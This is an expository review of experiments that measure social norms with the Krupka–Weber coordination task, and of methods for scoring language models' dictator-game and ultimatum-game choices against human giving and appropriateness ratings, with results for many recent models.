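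The most direct replication is *Measuring social norm variation across contexts* by Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025). In it, 751 Americans rated actions in either the standard or the bully game, using one of five methods. Two were the Krupka–Weber task with and without the bonus. In a third, people said how socially appropriate they themselves thought each action was. In the other two, people guessed the most common answer of that third group, again with or without a bonus.

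People rated taking as less appropriate than giving under every method, and the bonus made no detectable difference. But the gap varied in size by method. For divisions that leave the dictator ahead, ratings were 0.22 points lower in the bully game under the paid Krupka–Weber task, but 0.43 points lower when people answered directly. Huffman and colleagues suspect that raters who must guess what others will guess pay more attention to the final amounts, which are the same in both games. If so, a difference found with the Krupka–Weber task is probably real, but finding no difference is weaker evidence that the norms are the same.

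Almost half of the people doing the Krupka–Weber task also failed a comprehension question at first, compared with fewer than one in ten of those who answered directly. Their ratings were still close to the original ones, and only 3 of 22 differed significantly.

Huffman and colleagues then checked which ratings best explained the choices of Krupka and Weber's 106 dictators. The direct ratings did best, but the choices were only about two and a half times as likely under the formula with those ratings as with the new Krupka–Weber ratings, which is weak evidence for preferring one method over the other.

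For a dictator game with disinterested raters, an unpaid question seems to do about as well as the coordination game. The wording matters, though. The people who answered directly were still rating social appropriateness, which the instructions defined as what most people agree is correct or ethical. Huffman and colleagues advise against relying on such answers when a norm is controversial, because people may report their own views or whatever makes them look good.

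### Raters with something to gain

Payment might matter more when raters have a reason to distort their answers. A dictator who has just kept $10 presumably wants to believe this was acceptable. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, tested this with 114 students in Maastricht. Two thirds first played the dictator game for €10, half as dictators and half as recipients, and then rated the possible gifts. The other third only rated them. Everyone could earn €10 by matching the rating of one randomly chosen person from their own group.

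| Raters | Keeping everything | Equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Dictators | −0.86 | 0.84 |
| Recipients | −0.84 | 0.84 |
| Spectators | −0.81 | 0.82 |

The dictators were no more lenient than the others about keeping everything, and the groups' judgments did not differ significantly for any of the eleven gifts. With only 38 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small bias. Charness and colleagues, however, cite a study in which laboratory participants who had already played the dictator game reported somewhat different norms.

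Erkut and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment by Rustichini and Villeval, who asked people for their personal views of fairness before and after they played. People who had acted against their own earlier standards tended to change those standards afterwards. The experiments differ in both the question and the payment, so the comparison doesn't show which difference led the Maastricht dictators to answer honestly.

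*Incentivizing social norm elicitation* (Fallucchi, Fromell and Nosenzo, 2026) reports three studies with 5,114 participants in total, one of which separated prediction from payment. Participants in that study typed out ten strings of letters and numbers, then learned whether they had done better or worse than someone else. They then rated how appropriate it would be to give the better performer a 50p bonus. Everyone had to predict the most common rating, but only some could earn £1 for getting it right.

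Without this payment, those who stood to lose the bonus rated the rule at 0.63 on average, and those who stood to win it rated it at 0.71. With the payment, both averages were 0.67. So the payment prevented a self-serving bias that remained when people were only instructed to predict other people's ratings. That bias was small, however, and appeared clearly in only one of two rounds of data collection.

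In another of the three studies, Fallucchi and colleagues suspected that paying raters might do harm by making them more tolerant of profit-seeking. They asked raters to judge a company that raises the price of a drug when demand for it increases. Paid raters judged the company slightly more harshly (−0.87) than unpaid raters (−0.79). The third study tested whether men rate sexist behaviour differently when the survey shows a photograph of a female researcher instead of a male one. Their ratings did not differ, even when they were unpaid.

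These experiments support paying raters as a cheap precaution. Payment rarely changes their answers, but it can correct them when raters have a stake in the outcome.

### Whether raters agree on something other than a norm

The payment rewards agreement of any kind, so raters could in principle coordinate on something other than appropriateness, such as what they expect people to do. Krupka and Weber reply that if raters did this, the ratings would imply that nearly everybody expects an equal split. In their experiment, 83% of raters called the equal split "very appropriate", but only 15% of dictators in the standard game chose it. They also cite a study that asked for both ratings and beliefs about behaviour, in which those beliefs were not the main influence on the ratings.

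Another possibility is that raters choose any option that stands out. Fallucchi and colleagues tried to provoke this with a story about a doctor who ignores a beggar. The doctor has read an article calling it "very socially appropriate" to ignore beggars, which gives raters an obvious answer to coordinate on. If payment made people look for such hints, paid raters should have approved of the doctor more than unpaid raters did, but the averages were nearly equal (0.29 and 0.28). Charness and colleagues review similar attempts. In one, researchers put smiling and frowning faces next to the ratings. The faces had no effect when the norm was clear and some effect when it was unclear, but that effect did not replicate. In another, researchers restored the neutral option that Krupka and Weber had left out, and raters seemed to use it only for actions they really considered neutral.

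There is also positive evidence that the task measures norms. Krupka and Weber describe a study in which foreign-born students in the United States gave different ratings when they had to match the ratings of American students than when they had to match those of people from their home country. We would expect this if raters report the norms of a particular group. A norm profile, like a distribution of gifts, is therefore specific to a population.

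A harder problem is that a group may have several norms at once. The task produces one average rating per action, and two groups with opposite views can produce the same average as one group with a moderate view. The split over giving away all $10 could be an example. Charness and colleagues report several coexisting norms even in the dictator game, which most researchers had thought had one clear norm. When a newer method let people draw as many separate norm profiles as they thought existed, they drew four or five on average. Scattered ratings in the original task can hint at such divisions, but they can't show whether there are several norms or people are uncertain about one.

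### What personal norms add

The Krupka–Weber task deliberately sets private opinion aside, but private opinion may still affect what people do. In Bašić and Verrina (2020), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, the formula therefore has a third term:

U(a) = V(π(a)) + γS(a) + δP(a).

S(a) is how appropriate an individual thinks society finds action a, and P(a) is how appropriate the individual finds it. The weights γ and δ measure how much each matters to the individual's choices.

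To measure the two separately, Bašić and Verrina asked 250 people in Cologne to rate the same actions twice on a six-point scale. In one set of questions, participants gave what they thought was society's opinion, regardless of their own, and earned €0.30 for each answer that matched the most common one. In the other, they gave their own opinion, regardless of anyone else's, and earned nothing because there was no answer a personal opinion should match. About four weeks later, the same people came to a laboratory and played the games for money. The delay was meant to keep them from acting just to be consistent with their earlier answers.

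In the dictator game, ratings of social and personal appropriateness had a correlation of 0.72 but differed in 49.9% of cases. Both helped to predict what people gave. The estimated weights were 0.727 for each euro, 0.734 for social appropriateness and 1.399 for personal appropriateness. By the same calculation as before, people would give up about €2.02 to move from the bottom to the top of the social scale, and about €3.85 for the same move on the personal scale. The sum, €5.87, is close to Krupka and Weber's $5.66, so part of what their norm weight measures may be private conviction. However, the estimates are imprecise, and the two studies differ in other ways.

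Bašić and Verrina also varied whether participants' decisions were made public. In one condition, participants knew from the start that they would have to stand up at the end, say their first name and read their decisions aloud. The weight on social appropriateness in the dictator game rose from about 0.80 to 2.06, while the weight on personal appropriateness hardly changed. The same happened in a dictator game with a tax on gifts, but not when people decided which ultimatum offers to accept or whether to punish somebody else's selfishness.

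People who give half may be following a rule they believe in or one they think others will hold them to, and counting their gifts can't distinguish the two. These motives lead to different behaviour when nobody is watching, because someone who cares only about other people's approval then has less reason to give.

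## Testing a model against both benchmarks

To compare a language model with both benchmarks, a researcher needs data from the same game on how much people gave and how appropriate people found each possible gift. Krupka and Weber collected both for the dictator game, so their instructions are a convenient starting point. The researcher samples the model's choices, collects its appropriateness ratings separately, and scores the choices against each benchmark.

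### Collecting choices and ratings

To sample choices, the researcher sends the model the instructions for the game, asks how much it gives, records the answer and starts again in a new conversation. In one long conversation, each answer would depend on the earlier ones. The model might repeat itself, or vary its answers because it keeps getting the same question, whereas the human dictators decided without any such history.

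The model should get the same instructions as the people it is compared with. The prompt in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) gives the model 100 points and the partner none. That prompt works for comparing models with each other, but people who divided $10 in cash are a poor benchmark for a model that was given it.

The ratings come from separate conversations, in which the model reads about the game but does not play it. If it chose and rated in the same conversation, it could adjust one answer to fit the other. Preventing this with people requires a long delay between the two tasks, but with a model, starting a new conversation is enough.

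Both scores use only the model's choices and the human data. The model's ratings help to explain the scores by showing, for instance, whether a model that gives nothing also rates giving nothing as appropriate.

### Scoring the choices twice

For the descriptive distance, a good measure is the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. It is the smallest average number of dollars by which one would have to change people's gifts to turn their distribution into the model's. If F(k) is the share of the model's gifts that are $k or less, and H(k) is the same share for people, then in a $10 game with whole dollars

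distance = |F(0) − H(0)| + |F(1) − H(1)| + … + |F(9) − H(9)|.

The appropriateness score is the average of N(a) over the model's choices. It equals the sum of p(a) × N(a) over all a, where p(a) is the share of choices that are a.

In an invented group of people, 40% give $0, 10% each give $2, $3 and $4, and 30% give $5. N(a) comes from Krupka and Weber's ratings for the standard game. A model that always gives $5 is $5 away from the 40% who give nothing, which adds 2.0 to the distance. It is $3, $2 and $1 away from those who give $2, $3 and $4, which adds another 0.6.

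| Who is choosing | Descriptive distance | Appropriateness score |
|---|---|---|
| The invented people | 0 | −0.11 |
| Model that always gives $5 | 2.6 | 0.87 |
| Model that always gives $0 | 2.4 | −0.80 |
| Model that always gives $7 | 4.6 | 0.42 |
| Model that always gives $2 | 2.0 | −0.44 |
| Model that gives $0 half the time and $5 half the time | 0.5 | 0.04 |

The selfish model is slightly closer than the fair one to what people do, even though the two models' appropriateness scores are almost as far apart as this game allows. The selfish model would therefore rank above the fair one on distance alone, but last on appropriateness alone.

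If nobody leaves the recipient more than half, the distance of the always-$0 model is the average amount people leave, and the distance of the always-$5 model is $5 minus that average. The always-$0 model is therefore closer whenever the average is below $2.50. Krupka and Weber's dictators left the recipient with an average of $2.46 in the standard game and $3.11 in the bully game. The always-$0 model is closer to them in the standard game and the always-$5 model is closer in the bully game, even after allowing for the few dictators who left the recipient with more than half.

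Such small differences may also be due to chance. If the invented distribution came from 100 people, the gap of 0.2 between the fair and selfish models would have a standard error of about 0.4, so another 100 people could easily reverse the order. Splitting the human data at random and comparing the halves is one way to estimate how much difference chance produces. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* with moral ratings on a scale from −4 to 4. The averages from the two halves differed by 0.23 points, so a model can't be expected to match the human averages much more closely than that.

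By Wasserstein distance, the model that always gives $2 is closer to people than either the selfish or the fair model. Only a tenth of people give $2, but it is never very far from what anyone gives. Total variation distance avoids this result by measuring what share of the gifts would have to change, regardless of the amount. By that measure, the always-$2 model is at 0.9, the fair one at 0.7 and the selfish one at 0.6. It is sensible to report both measures, as Dillion and colleagues do, and a chart of the two distributions also helps.

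Appropriateness scores are comparable only if they come from the same norm profile. A model that always gave half would score 0.87 on Krupka and Weber's ratings but at most 0.56 on König-Kersting's.

### Giving the Krupka–Weber task to a model

No published study appears to have given the full Krupka–Weber task to a language model. The closest is *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), which gave the task to 1,160 people in the United Kingdom. They rated eleven ways of splitting £10, and for half the participants, the money was divided by a language model acting for a human. The study therefore measures human norms about models. Having a model do the rating requires four changes to the task.

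The first is the payment. A model can't spend a bonus, so promising one only adds a sentence to the prompt. This may matter less than it seems, since paying human raters rarely changed their answers. But raters also learn from the payment rule what counts as a correct answer, so the prompt has to include that information in some form.

The second is whom the model should match. A human rater asked to match "the others" knows that these are the other people in the session. For a model, "the others" could be people or copies of itself. Copies could match each other perfectly by always answering "somewhat appropriate", whatever the action. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) studies models in games like this, where players must choose the same option without communicating.

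Agreement among copies would not be a norm in any case. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) gives the example of animals in a dry landscape that all drink at the same water source because of where the water is, not because of a norm. Agents that independently work out the same best response don't have a norm either, since a norm also needs a community that keeps it in place. The prompt should therefore name the human population and the survey, for example "American adults who answered this same question".

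The third is that repeated answers from one model are not a sample of raters. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces the problem to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. Such a model may correctly describe how a population's answers are spread, but its own repeated answers don't match that spread. Two hundred of its ratings would suggest far more agreement than ratings from two hundred people.

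Dillion and colleagues found that models generally matched the distribution of human answers more closely when asked to estimate it directly than when asked the same question repeatedly. They compared the models' output with judgements of 144 moral scenarios from 727 Americans and survey answers about family values from 32 countries. In one condition, a model answered each question 500 times. In the others, it estimated once either the share of people who would choose each answer or the average and standard deviation of the answers. The best format depended on the model. GPT-5 did well when it estimated shares, while Qwen-3-32B, a smaller model, gave usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios and did better with averages and standard deviations.

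This advice applies to predictions about people. When a researcher measures the model's own choices, a narrow spread is part of the result. If a model gives half every time, its users will get half, however well it can describe the variety among people.

Fourth, the published ratings, like the published gifts, may be in the training data, so a model that reproduces the norm profile may have memorised it. One can estimate how much memorisation helps by comparing familiar material with new material, as Dillion and colleagues did with 72 older scenarios and 72 new ones. Correlations between models and people were 0.97 to 0.98 for the older scenarios and 0.89 to 0.95 for the new ones, where the average error was not significantly larger. Memorisation seems to have helped only a little, but few of those scenarios can be as well known as the dictator game, so it may help more with the game.

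### What the model approves of, and what it predicts

A prompt about norms can ask at least three different questions, and the model's own choice is a separate matter again.

| What one wants to know | Question for the model | Human data for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| What the model calls appropriate | "How appropriate is it to give $2?" | Norm profile |
| What it predicts people will call appropriate | "What rating will most people in this survey give to a $2 gift?" | Norm profile |
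| What it predicts people will do | "What share of people will give $2?" | Distribution of gifts |
| What it chooses | "How much do you give?" | Both |

The original Krupka–Weber instructions mix the first two questions, which makes little difference with people in the dictator game. Nobody knows whether it makes a difference with models, so it is safer to ask the two questions in separate conversations.

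*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) found a large gap between what models judge to be right and what they predict people will do. It tested six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime, varying how well the witness knows the culprit. Each model answered whether it is right to report the crime, whether people would report it, and whether it would report it itself. On average, the models judged reporting to be right in more than 90% of cases and answered about as often that they would report the crime themselves. But they predicted that people would report it only about half the time, and less often when the culprit was a friend or relative.

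If the same holds in money games, a model that always gives half may still correctly predict that many people keep everything. Its large descriptive distance would then come from how it chooses, not from wrong predictions about people. Scoring its predicted distribution of gifts in the same way as its choices would test this. A model could have a distance of 2.6 for its choices and close to zero for its predictions.

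The whistleblowing result is limited because almost everybody approves of reporting a serious crime, so the scenarios leave little room for disagreement about what is right. The human check on the models' predictions was also small, and it mixed the two norms. Four annotators judged whether each of 80 cases should be reported, but the study compared their answers with the models' predictions of whether people do report.

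A model's answer may lean towards the norm even when the question clearly asks about behaviour. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) finds that models' sampled answers shift away from what is statistically likely and towards an ideal. A model asked to predict a typical gift might therefore overestimate it.

*Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) asked 871 Americans what observers of 450 everyday norm violations would do and what they should do. Participants often expected gossip, for example, but did not approve of it. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, answered the same questions. They predicted too much punishment, especially by strangers, whom participants mostly expected to do nothing. When the observers were friends, relatives or acquaintances of the offender, the models were also worse at predicting what participants thought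 observers should do than what they thought observers would do.

Each scenario had as few as three human raters, so some of the models' apparent errors must come from noise in the human answers. Still, the bias towards punishment is worth checking in the ultimatum game, where responders can punish a proposer by rejecting a low offer. A model with this bias would expect too many rejections and might make high offers for that reason alone.

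### How well models know human norms

Models predict very well how appropriate people find a behaviour, at least in the United States. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, tested GPT-4.5 on 555 scenarios that combine a behaviour with a place, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. An equal number of Americans each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's predictions of the average ratings were off by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than any of the 555 people had. On the same test later in 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each did better than at least 96% of people.

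But GPT-4.5 predicted the average rating, while the people gave their own ratings. Someone who sees nothing wrong with singing on a bus, but knows that most people disapprove, would rate it as appropriate and so count as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues argue that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared norm anyway. That is plausible, but it doesn't remove the model's advantage. The Krupka–Weber task would be a fairer comparison because its human raters also try to predict others' answers.

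The models tended to make errors in the same direction. People rated reading in church 6.43 on average, presumably because they thought of hymns and scripture, but GPT-4.5 predicted 2.73, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also predicted too low a rating. Correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, so asking a second model is not an independent check on the first.

GPT-5 predicted the order of the scenarios better than GPT-4.5, with a higher correlation with the human averages, but its ratings had a larger average error. A comparison between a model's norm profile and the human one should report both correlation and average error, since a model could rank all eleven gifts correctly and still be far too lenient about keeping everything.

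Models do much worse outside the United States. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) uses ratings of 150 scenarios from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, estimated each society's average ratings. The differences they predicted between societies were less than half as large as the real ones. They were also poor at predicting which societies are stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations of only 0.23 to 0.33. Asking in the local language helped a little, but asking directly how appropriate the behaviour is in that society, instead of asking for a prediction of the survey average, did not solve the problem.

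When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings that were closer to their ratings for the United States than to those for any other of the 90 societies. For the fourth model, the United States was the second closest. The ratings real Americans gave were not an especially close match, ranking between 4th and 24th. Leaving the society out of a prompt therefore seems to produce the model's idea of American norms rather than a neutral answer, and that idea differs somewhat from what Americans think.

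None of these scenarios involves dividing money, but work on cooperation comes closer. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) wrote 43,200 prompts in which one person either gives something up to help another or refuses. Each prompt also gives the person in need a good or bad reputation. They had 21 models judge whether the potential helper was good or bad. A model's share of "good" verdicts for each combination of action and reputation is in effect a small norm profile of that model.

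Nearly all the models agreed that helping a person of good reputation is good and refusing is bad. They disagreed about people with bad reputations. Most approved of helping them but split over whether to approve of refusing as well. Llama 3.3 70B came close to a rule that one should refuse, and a few models disapproved of many of those who helped. Such differences can greatly affect cooperation. Pires and colleagues simulated a population in which everybody judges others by the same fixed rule and copies successful behaviour. The level of cooperation ranged from about 0.96 under the rule closest to Llama 3.3's to about 0.24 under a rule that condemns anybody who deals with a person of bad reputation.

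The standard dictator game is probably one of the easy cases, because the recipient is a stranger and the dictator knows nothing bad about them. A model that scores well there might judge quite differently if the recipient had cheated somebody in an earlier round. Since these are the models' own judgements, their agreement with each other doesn't show that people would agree with them.

### The objection that models do not simulate human psychology

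Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that good matches like these are misleading. They think models generalise to text that looks similar, while people respond to what it means. They took 30 moral scenarios on which models and people agreed almost perfectly and changed a few words to alter the meaning substantially. For example, a person who campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became one who campaigned to release rightfully convicted prisoners. On a scale from −4 to 4, the average human rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's rating fell only from 3.86 to 3.81.

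Across all the scenarios, the changes shifted human ratings by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Ratings from Centaur, a model trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments, shifted by 1.25. The correlations between models and people dropped from at least 0.97 to about 0.5 or 0.6.

Dillion and colleagues, whose earlier scenarios this criticism targeted, reply that many of the reworded scenarios make little sense. In one, somebody rescues a tree from an injured kitten. People found the reworded scenarios more confusing and disagreed more about them. In the new data, the models' error was 1.08 points larger for these scenarios than for the originals. Adjusting for confusion and disagreement reduced the difference to 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant. The models also did well on Dillion and colleagues' own rewritten scenarios, which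 also changed the meaning but were easier to understand.

This reply is only partly convincing. With 30 pairs of scenarios, the adjusted difference could be anything from slightly below zero to 1.08, which is as large as before. And nothing about the rightfully convicted prisoners is confusing. On the other hand, Schröder and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Centaur, all of which are far behind current models, so their results are weak evidence of how a model of late 2026 would do.

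Both sides would accept that researchers should check a model against new human data, and the dictator game is a natural way to do so. People judge selfish divisions more harshly in the bully game than in the standard game, so a model that rates them the same in both fails to reproduce a distinction people make. These ratings are public and may be in the model's training data, so a new pair of games would be a stronger test.

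### Estimating a model's norm weight

The two scores describe what a model chose in one game. The norm weight, γ, is meant to measure how the model would trade money against appropriateness in general. The researcher estimates it with the formula that Krupka and Weber fitted to people's partly random choices, which puts a weight w on each dollar the model keeps and γ on each point of appropriateness. A standard statistical program finds the values of w and γ that make the observed choices most likely. The ratio γ/w is the number of dollars the model would give up for one point of appropriateness, which was $2.83 for Krupka and Weber's dictators.

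The ratio is a better figure to report than γ alone. Raising the temperature makes a model's choices more random, which lowers both weights but should leave their ratio about the same.

This method fails for a model that always gives the same answer. If it always gives $5, every ratio above $2.99 fits equally well, so the data set only a lower limit. If it always gives $0, they set only an upper limit. No ratio fits a model that always gives $7, because a $5 gift would leave it with more money and is also more appropriate. This model may be responding to something the formula leaves out, such as the recipient's welfare, or it may have misunderstood the game.

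The solution is to vary how much money the model gives up by choosing the more appropriate option. Suppose it has to choose between $5 for each player and a larger sum for itself with nothing for the other player. Suppose also that people rate the appropriateness of these options at 0.87 and −0.80, however large the sum is. If the model splits equally until the larger sum reaches $12 and then switches, it gives up at most $7 for 1.67 points of appropriateness, or about $4.19 a point. In a real study, people would have to rate both options at each larger sum, since their ratings may well depend on it.

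The researcher also has to decide whose ratings to use for N(a). Human ratings show how strongly the model's choices follow the human norm, while the model's own ratings show how strongly its choices follow what it rates as appropriate. If the model rates keeping everything as appropriate and then keeps everything, its choices will appear to give no weight to the human norm but will be consistent with its own ratings.

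Even a precise estimate of the norm weight means something different for a model than for a person. A person who gives away $5 in a dictator game goes home with $5 less, but a model loses nothing. The model's norm weight summarises a pattern in its answers, and that pattern could change when the money belongs to a user.

### What can go wrong

Prompt wording can change both how models play and how they judge people. Ma's *Can Machines Think Like Humans* compared models in dictator games and found that their behaviour depended on the model and the phrasing of the prompt, without any clear pattern. Pires and colleagues found that nearly all their models judged people somewhat differently depending on the gender and cultural background that the people's names suggested. When the researchers told several models to aim for as much cooperation as possible, the models became more inclined to judge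 people by whether they had helped, regardless of whom they had helped.

A researcher should therefore write several versions of the instructions that mean the same thing and report how much the scores vary between them. This variation is a better guide to uncertainty than the number of answers, because a thousand answers to one prompt give a precise estimate of the model's behaviour on that prompt but very little information about its behaviour on others.

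The prompt should make clear whether the model is playing for itself, advising a user, acting for a user or imitating a person, because the role can change its choices. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, Llama 3.3 made very different offers as a player and as an adviser. Ma found that telling a model to be a particular kind of person does not guarantee humanlike choices. A researcher who wants to know how a model will behave as somebody's agent has to test it in that role.

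*Misread rules.* A model that answers "7" may mean that it gives $7 or keeps $7. In the invented example, giving $7 has a distance of 4.6 and a score of 0.42. If the model meant to keep $7, it gave $3, and the correct figures are 2.0 and −0.16. It is better to ask for both amounts and check that they add up to $10. In separate conversations, the model should also answer a few comprehension questions, such as what each player receives after a certain choice. Many human raters fail such questions, so the fair comparison is with people who passed them.

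*Refusals and unusable answers.* Some models may decline to play, or reply that they have no use for money. Dropping these answers could bias the results, because a model might refuse more often when it would otherwise have made a selfish choice. Dillion and colleagues repeated a failed prompt once and, if it failed again, recorded the answer as missing. This rule is reasonable if the researcher sets it in advance and reports how often it applied.

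It also helps to work out how much the missing answers could change the score. If a model gives $5 in 80 of 100 conversations and refuses in the other 20, its appropriateness score is 0.87 when the refusals are left out. If it would have kept everything in those 20 conversations, including them would lower the score to 0.54.

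## When models are fairer than people, and when they are not

Few published experiments score a model against both benchmarks. In most, researchers compare the model's average gift with a human average and call the model fairer, or more generous, if it gives more. Some models give more than people, but others give far less, and the same model can do either, depending on its role and the wording of the prompt. The newest models in the experiments below came out in late 2025, so the numbers may not hold for later models.

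### Near-equal splits

Cook and colleagues tested ten models with downloadable weights in a version of the dictator game where the recipient can reject the offer, but the dictator then keeps the whole pot. A selfish player therefore still offers nothing. Each model answered 120 times, in three roles: advising "Player A" on what to offer Player B, playing as Player A itself, or dividing the pot with the user. The table shows the average offers for small pots when the prompt did not ask for reasons.

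| Model | Advising Player A | Playing as Player A | Dividing with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% | 34% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
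| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |

As Player A, eight of the ten models offered between 44% and 54% of the pot, while human dictators give 28% on average. The size of the pot made almost no difference.

A generous offer to the user could be a way of pleasing them rather than a sign of fairness. This probably isn't the main reason for the near-equal splits, since seven of the ten models gave Player B at least as much as they gave the user. But it may explain why Maverick offered the user 20% and Player B almost nothing.

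Some of the models may also have mistaken the game for the ultimatum game. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by saying that offers of around 40–50% "are commonly accepted". Gemma 3, which offered nothing, described its strategy as a bet that the recipient would accept a small amount. But in this game, a selfish dictator would be happy with a rejection. Comprehension questions would have shown how many of the equal splits resulted from this confusion.

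### How strongly the models dislike inequality

Cook and colleagues also estimated Fehr–Schmidt weights for the models and concluded that nearly all of them dislike inequality more than people do. The published estimates are natural logarithms of the weights, so the 0.423 for Mistral Small 3.1 means a weight of e^0.423, or 1.53. The letters are also swapped from the usual notation, with α as the weight on being ahead and β as the weight on being behind. The table gives the converted weights alongside the pooled human estimates from Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis.

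| Who is choosing | Weight on being ahead | Weight on being behind |
|---|---|---|
| People, pooled estimate | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 |
| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | 1.72 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | 1.86 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 |
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 |

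Gemma 3 is missing because it always offered nothing, which left no variation to estimate from.

Cook and colleagues use different human figures. They cite Nunnari and Pozzi for logged values of −0.86 for α and −0.71 for β, which convert to 0.42 and 0.49. They therefore compare the models' weight on being ahead with 0.42, which is closer to the pooled human weight on being behind (0.47) than to the pooled weight on being ahead (0.33). They may have matched the parameters by letter rather than by meaning, since Nunnari and Pozzi use α for being behind. The difference hardly affects the conclusion, because every model except Maverick is far above both 0.33 and 0.42.

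A bigger problem is that offers in a dictator game can't determine how large these weights are. As the model offers a larger share, its utility changes at a rate of 2α − 1 until the split is equal and falls at a rate of 1 + 2β after that. The probability of each offer depends only on these two rates divided by λ, the amount of randomness in the model's choices. The offers therefore provide two quantities for estimating three unknowns (α, β and λ), so many combinations fit equally well. For Mistral Small 3.1, weights of 1.01 and 0.79 with half as much randomness predict the same offers as the published 1.53 and 2.09.

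If we assume that no model enjoys being behind, the smallest weight on being ahead that fits the data is about 0.70 for Mistral Small 3.1 and higher for the other models, except Maverick. These minimums are well above the human average. The offers therefore support the conclusion that most of these models dislike being ahead more than the average person does, but they don't establish how many times more. Taken literally, a weight above 1 would mean that a model would destroy a dollar of its own just to reduce its lead, which the experiment did not test.

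The weights also seem to describe the models in only one role. The weights for Mistral Small 3.1 imply an average offer of about 43%, close to what it offered as Player A but far from the 1% it recommended as an adviser.

### Models that reason before they answer

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* compares four models that answer directly with models from the same companies that write out their reasoning first. Each model played six games 100 times. In the paper's version of the public goods game, each of four players contributes either all 100 of their points or none.

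| Company | Average gift as dictator, without and with reasoning | Contributed to the pool, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 50%, 42% | 96%, 20% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 47%, 30% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 49%, 28% | 23%, 0% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking) | 41%, 32% | 99%, 93% |

The reasoning model gave less in every pair, though Claude remained highly cooperative in the public goods game.

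Whether reasoning made the models less human depends on the benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 gave 28% on average, the same as people, while DeepSeek-V3 gave far more, at 49%. But R1 gave close to 28% nearly every time, with a standard deviation of only 4 percentage points, whereas people most often give nothing or half. R1's gifts were also further than V3's from what people approve of. Krupka and Weber's raters scored a $3 gift, close to R1's average, at −0.16 and a $5 gift, close to V3's, at 0.87.

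The models in each pair may differ in more than reasoning, so the experimenters also made GPT-4o reason step by step in the public goods game. It contributed 96% of the time when it answered at once and 33% of the time after 15 steps. Most of the drop came by the fifth or sixth step. This is better evidence that reasoning itself reduces cooperation. However, GPT-4o generated the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". An instruction like that could reduce cooperation without any deeper reasoning.

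*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* also reports that reasoning models punish less, but this finding is less consistent. In one game, the model could pay to take points from a player who had taken some from somebody else. GPT-4o did so 98% of the time and o1 59%, and Google's reasoning model also punished less than its counterpart. But DeepSeek-R1 punished slightly more than V3 (100% against 95%). As a responder in the ultimatum game, R1 demanded at least 22% on average, compared with V3's 10%. R1's minimum is close to the level below which people in industrial societies often reject offers.

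### Offers above half

People who propose a division in the ultimatum game offer slightly more than 40% on average. Araujo and Uhlig collected offers from six models in 16 situations. They varied the sum from $10 to $10,000, whether the model played for itself or advised a human, and whether the other player was a human or an AI. The averages were:

| Model | Average offer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% |
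| Gemma 3 | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller version) | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.3 | 44.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 67.9% |

Three of the models offered less than people do, and two offered well over half. Aversion to inequality can't explain offers above half, because they leave the responder with more than the proposer. Self-interest doesn't explain them well either, since a proposer who fears rejection has little reason to offer more than an equal split.

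The models' stated reasons were mostly about avoiding rejection. Mistral, for example, advised a user to keep $1 and offer $9 to another AI. Araujo and Uhlig conclude from such explanations that the very high offers are not errors, but they warn that a model's stated reasons don't reliably show how it arrived at an offer.

Llama 3.3 offered another AI about 92% of $10 when it played for itself. Its stated minimum as the responder was about 2%. If the other AI had the same minimum, Llama 3.3 could have kept nearly everything. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that Llama 3.3, when playing for itself, gave up about 96% of what it could have earned.

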